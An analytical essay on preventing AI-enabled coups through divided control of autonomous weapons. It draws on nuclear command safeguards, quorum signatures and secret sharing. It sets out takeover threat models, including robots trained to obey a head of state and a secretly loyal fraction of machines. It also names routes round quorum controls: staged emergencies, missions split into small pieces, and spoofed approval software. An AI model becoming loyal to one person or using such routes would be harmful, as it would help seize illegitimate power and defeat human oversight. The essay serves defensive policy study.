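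That uncertainty grows with the number of people a plan requires. Suppose each participant independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing or raising the alarm. With 100 soldiers, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If machines replace the soldiers and only five people are still needed, it rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Soldiers do not decide independently, since fear can keep a whole unit silent and one refusal can encourage others. Even so, a plotter who needs only five people can choose friends, which probably isn't possible with a hundred.

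A smaller staff is easier to vet. If 1,000 controllers replaced the 100,000 staff in the earlier example, and the same 1 in 10,000 were malicious, there would be only about a 10 percent chance that at least one controller was malicious. The army could also vet each of them much more thoroughly. But if each controller directed 100 times as many weapons, a malicious one could do 100 times as much damage. Incidents would be rarer but could be far worse, as with a fleet that shares a single flaw.

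A controller may also have less chance to object than a soldier had. He might set a mission's limits in the morning without knowing which building a drone will attack that afternoon. A soldier at the building would have seen any children in the doorway and could have objected.

### Machines loyal to one leader

Forethought argues that a head of state could take control openly, without hacking anything or secretly making the software loyal to them. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but AI systems that obeyed only the leader could replace them all.

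In one of the report's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which comes first when they conflict. The robots later carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could help him seize power.

The law makes the head of state the robots' commander, so nobody has to break into them or forge an order. But the law does not entitle him to use them to stay in office after losing an election. If he does, he has taken them over, because he is not their rightful commander for that purpose.

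One objection is that armed forces guard their command structures closely and would not accept weapons that answered to one person. Forethought largely agrees. It does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, and it expects military systems to face heavy scrutiny and pressure to make them obey the law. It also expects armed forces to be cautious about full autonomy, but worries that competition with a rival could lead them to deploy it before adequate safeguards are in place. Like a coup by hacking, this scenario depends on machines that can replace soldiers completely.

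The reply is convincing when the plotter is a colonel or a contractor, who would have to get an unusual chain of command past engineers, lawyers, rival officers and the officials who approve new weapons. It is weaker when the plotter is a head of state, because a command structure exists to carry out orders from the top, and a head of state can often replace the people who object. In the United States, for example, the president can dismiss the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who can waive the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon in urgent cases.

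Developers could train the machines to refuse illegal orders, and Forethought wants military AI to follow the law. This would restore something like the soldier's refusal on a larger scale, since every machine would refuse together. But if they all mistook a lawful order for an illegal one, the army could lose the use of its whole force in the middle of a battle, and an enemy would try to cause this. Commanders would therefore want a way to overrule the machines, and whoever controlled it could also make them carry out an illegal order.

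Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the limit might have to be low. A written rule would not stop a leader who was prepared to break the law, so the systems themselves would have to enforce the limit. Nobody should be able to change it alone.

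## Can control be divided so that no one person can seize it?

Under quorum control, an action needs the consent of a set number of people. Armed forces have used it longest for nuclear weapons, where a single disloyal or unstable officer could otherwise kill millions of people.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict between these requirements the always/never dilemma. Each extra lock or approval makes unauthorised use harder, but can also fail and block a genuine order. Scott Sagan writes, in a passage reproduced on the web page *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the commands in charge of American nuclear weapons "have been asked to do the impossible".

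The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) notes that launching a Titan II missile required turning two keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, from The President and the Bomb, makes an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon's security. The exception is sensible, since a guard should not wait for a partner while a weapon burns, but it also gives an insider a reason to stage an emergency.

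A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In about 1960, American inspectors at a German airfield found a plane loaded with nuclear weapons, ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot started to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and one of them told him to shoot the bomb instead.

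Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the locks were meant for weapons that allies held or an enemy might capture, not to stop rogue American officers. *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post to the same list, says that senior generals resisted the locks anyway, partly because they thought President Kennedy's order showed that he distrusted them.

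A coded lock transfers control from whoever has the weapon to whoever has the code, but it does not by itself divide control.

### The launch code of eight zeros

In 2004, Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to 00000000 until 1977, because it worried more about delays than about unauthorised launches. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used that code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

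Blair (2015) cited documents in reply. A 1973 technical manual says the code switches in the launch centre would normally be set to eight zeros, and the crew's checklist had no step for entering anything else. The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a project to remove the code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead. The command wanted this change so that one officer could sleep while the other stayed on duty. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule.

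The Air Force's denial may depend on a narrow meaning of "code". But the documents strongly support Blair's main point that before 1977 the crews already had everything the lock required. The documents do not show that anyone set permissive action links to zeros. As Bellovin points out, the Minuteman panel controlled the missile, whereas a permissive action link is inside the warhead.

The Air Force had a strong reason to favour "always", because it can measure readiness. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a 2020 instruction that defines the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out. Nobody can measure the chance of a rogue launch in the same way, so a commander who weakens a safeguard sees the gain in readiness immediately but may never see the added risk.

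### The president's sole authority

The locks on US nuclear weapons do not constrain the president, who alone can order their use and need not consult anyone (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). The code on the card he carries only proves who he is. A command centre then sends the launch crews the order and the codes that unlock the missiles. In nearly every nuclear-armed state, this authority belongs to one head of state, according to Wellerstein (2020).

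Many people have to act on a launch order, but giving it does not require their agreement. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if all six officers in the other three crews refused. The low threshold also keeps the missiles usable if an enemy has killed three of the crews.

Launch crews cannot judge whether the order is lawful either, because they do not know why the president gave it or whether the country is under attack. Officers at the command centre know more, and the law obliges them to refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that it was theoretically possible for those officers to simply obey an illegal order, but that he could not imagine it. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, saw little protection against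 a president who became erratic during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is legal.

In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order from President Nixon, whose behaviour had alarmed him. This improvised rule in effect required a second official to agree, but the officers had no legal duty to follow it.

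Some experts and members of Congress want to require a second official's consent to a nuclear launch, at least for a first strike. Knight-Boyle doubts that the constitution allows anyone to veto the commander-in-chief. The usual candidate is the Secretary of Defense, whom the president appoints, so the check might be weak. The president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to an attack, and the country might be unable to respond if the second official were dead or disagreed. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system, and that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove its dangers.

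Her argument about time is much weaker for autonomous forces used at home, because a president who wanted to send armed robots into the capital could nearly always wait an hour for a second signature.

### Splitting a secret with a curve

The simplest way to divide a code is to give each person part of it. Some early nuclear locks let two people each hold half of a four-digit code. But someone who knows two of the digits has only 100 combinations left to try, instead of 10,000.

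In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method. His paper began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each person a single number.

It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. Suppose an army wants any three of five officers to be able to recover the secret number 7. It picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

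f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

The five officers receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of them can work out the whole curve and read off the secret. For the first three officers, whose numbers are y₁, y₂ and y₃, the calculation is

3y₁ − 3y₂ + y₃ = 30 − 45 + 22 = 7

If only the first two officers cooperate, they know that the secret is y₃ − 15, but they do not know y₃. Real systems use numbers that wrap around at a large prime, like hours on a clock. As far as the two officers can tell, every possible secret is then equally likely, so a faster computer would not help them. To require k people instead of three, the army uses a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1.

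The method exposes the secret key twice, first to whoever draws the curve and later to the computer that combines the shares. That computer could store the key and use it again without the consent of the people who hold the shares.

Orders to a drone are safer if a single key is never assembled. Each of five officers can have a separate signing key, and the drone can check that an order carries valid signatures from three of them. Sending three signatures instead of one adds only about a second, even over a slow link, and the signatures record who approved the order. Newer methods let the officers produce one joint signature without bringing their shares of the key together. Shamir's original method is still useful for protecting a backup copy of a key that the army hopes never to need.

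### How many should have to agree

Suppose each of five key-holders has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when an urgent order has to go out. If an order requires k signatures, a corrupt quorum exists when at least k holders are corrupt, and paralysis occurs when fewer than k can be reached. The table gives the chance of each, assuming the five holders are independent.

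| Signatures required | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 | About 1 in 20 million | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

Suppose each of five people independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a 90% chance of being available. If three signatures are required, the chance that enough people are corrupt to supply them is roughly 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000, because there are 10 ways to choose three people from five. If all five must sign, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

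Requiring three of the five holders to sign is a good compromise for most purposes. Requiring all five makes a corrupt quorum about 100,000 times less likely, but it would leave the force unable to act in 41 percent of emergencies. A single corrupt holder could also block action by refusing to sign, which raises that figure to about 44 percent.

### Why the real odds are worse

American nuclear warheads contain two safety switches that should stay open in a fire or crash. If each switch fails in one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. Designers give the switches different activating signals to make the failures more independent. Engineers can test whether heat or shock makes both switches fail, but there is no comparable test for whether officers who share control would join the same takeover.

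The most obvious problem is a shared superior. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the general who commands all five key-holders is corrupt and that they obey him. The chance of a corrupt quorum is then about 1 in 1,000, whether the rule requires three signatures or five. For three, that is 100 times the figure in the table. An army can reduce the risk by choosing key-holders from separate services and civilian institutions, so that their careers do not depend on the same person. However, these key-holders may take longer to reach and know less about the weapon.

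Attackers can also coerce several people at once, as the gang that robbed the Northern Bank did when it took two managers' families hostage. A larger quorum forces a gang to find and threaten more people, which is especially hard if the holders live far apart and their names are secret. But a head of state who controls the police could arrest every holder's family in one night.

Deception may be the easiest attack because it doesn't require anyone to be disloyal. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve such transfers. The thieves had altered the software that showed transactions to the approvers, who saw a routine transfer while signing something else. The FBI blamed North Korea. The case is strong evidence that a quorum can fail completely when all its members rely on the same software to see what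 they are approving.

Military key-holders could use separate devices from different makers, with each device interpreting each order independently. The holders also need the expertise to recognise a harmful order, which many of Microsoft's "digital escorts" lacked.

Absences are not independent either. If an enemy killed two of the five key-holders, the remaining three would all have to be available to form a quorum, and the chance of paralysis would rise from 0.9 percent to 27 percent. The quorum rule would also let an enemy disable the force by killing three key-holders, and the force could not act again until somebody appointed replacements.

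### What a quorum could control in an autonomous force

Quorum control suits decisions that are rare, important and not urgent. For an autonomous force, these could include:

- activating a large group of weapons, or any weapons inside the country
- setting the rules for targets, such as the area, the permitted kinds of vehicle and the time limit
- approving new software or a new AI model
- adding, replacing or cancelling the keys that authorise orders

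Joint approval cannot cover each shot. A system that intercepts missiles may have only seconds to fire, and a drone under radio silence cannot request approval. Even approving each mission may take too much work. If an army flew 1,000 missions a day and three officers each spent ten minutes checking every one, the checks would take 500 hours a day, which would require more than 60 officers on eight-hour shifts. Many would probably start approving missions without checking them.

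The quorum would do better to approve limits that cover many missions. For example, it could allow drones to attack armoured vehicles in one valley until midnight. A single officer could then launch each drone within those limits. He might still misuse a drone inside the valley, but he could not send it to a town outside.

Stopping a weapon should usually require fewer people than starting it, because people can die during a delay if the weapon is attacking the wrong target. But if one person can stop the whole force, one disloyal officer can disable it during a battle. An army could let any one officer stop a single mission but require two or three to stop the whole force.

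The drone itself should check the signatures, ideally in a small, verified program that its AI model cannot alter. If the ground station checks them, an attacker who controls that computer can skip the check and send the drone an order. Designers of nuclear weapons similarly put the coded lock inside the warhead, where removing the missile's controls would not defeat it.

Armed forces will want a simpler rule for when they cannot reach the quorum. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if there was no time or means to contact him. According to Knight-Boyle, McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned Kennedy in 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Better communications let later presidents withdraw these permissions, and the last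 known formal one ended in 1992.

A fallback that lets fewer people control autonomous weapons in an emergency would create a risk of takeover, because an insider might cause the emergency. If the system normally requires three signatures but only one when the network is down, a disloyal officer needs one signature and a way to bring down the network. A safer fallback would let weapons defend their own positions but not move or accept new targets.

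### Changing the rule

A quorum is no stronger than the easiest way to change it. If a mission needs three signatures but a software update needs one, an attacker with one signature can use an update to remove the check. If one administrator can add key-holders, he can add three people he controls. Changes to the software, the list of holders and the quorum rule therefore need at least as many signatures as the actions the quorum protects.

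This makes it harder to recover from accidents. A holder who resigns or is kidnapped has to lose his key, just as a captured drone does, and if three of the five die together, the other two cannot appoint anyone. An army could give a second group, drawn from other institutions, the power to appoint replacements after a delay of several days. The delay would give honest officials time to notice and cancel a false appointment, but an army at war might not be able to wait that long.

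A head of state who can dismiss key holders could take control without attacking the keys, by replacing anyone who refuses to sign until three agree. Having the legislature or the courts choose some of the holders, and protecting those holders from dismissal, would help. The constitutional objections to requiring a second signature on nuclear orders would apply here too, at least in the United States.

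Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while trying to seize power. It argues that some would survive, because no one person can remove technically enforced terms of service or government oversight. That is plausible as long as the leader cannot compel the people who run those safeguards.

### Dividing command among officials

Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI for a coup. This could mean giving ten officials command of a tenth of the machines each, but a tenth might be enough to stage one. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson says a coup could succeed if 10 percent of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis.

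Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that most soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers side with them and the announcement comes true. Dividing the force among ten commanders, like dividing it among several designs, makes it more likely that somebody can attempt a coup. The other nine would have to learn of the attempt quickly and have the authority to stop it.

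Requiring several officials to approve any large operation prevents one person from ordering it alone, but a plotter might split the operation into a hundred small missions that each need only one signature. A drone out of contact cannot count how many others are flying. The officials could instead jointly issue each commander a fixed number of signed permits, each valid for one drone and one day. A commander with 50 permits could launch 50 drones without further approval, but not 500. If he needed more during a surprise attack, he would have to wait for the officials to issue more permits.

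### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A quorum can still agree to an illegal order, so machines that refuse such orders, as Forethought proposes, would be a further check. But Davidson told Filan that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow only the commander-in-chief's instructions.

Even a machine built to obey the law would often struggle to tell what the law required. In 2025, President Trump sent 2,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. When Knight-Boyle described the deployment, long after it began, courts were still considering whether it was legal. A robot would have had to decide that on the day it was ordered in, and either answer would have meant siding with the president or his opponents.

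Whether an order is lawful can also depend on facts that the weapon does not have. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that a nuclear strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it saved 170 million Americans, but somebody would have to demonstrate that it would. Like the officers in the missile bunker, a drone ordered to attack a building may have no way to check the intelligence behind the order, and anyone who can write a false justification can deceive it.

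Refusal is also not always enough to stop a coup. In Davidson's example, the 90 percent of machines that do nothing help the plotter. To stop him, they would have to act against the other machines, which means deciding during a constitutional crisis who the rightful commander is. Few governments would want their weapons to make that decision, and a plotter would try to convince the machines that his opponents were staging the coup.

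Narrow rules that a machine can check can work better. For example, designers could block a system from operating inside its own country unless both the executive and the legislature sign the order. This would stop a president from ordering a domestic operation alone, though it wouldn't settle whether the operation was lawful. But if false navigation signals placed a drone at the front over its own capital, the rule would stop it from fighting.
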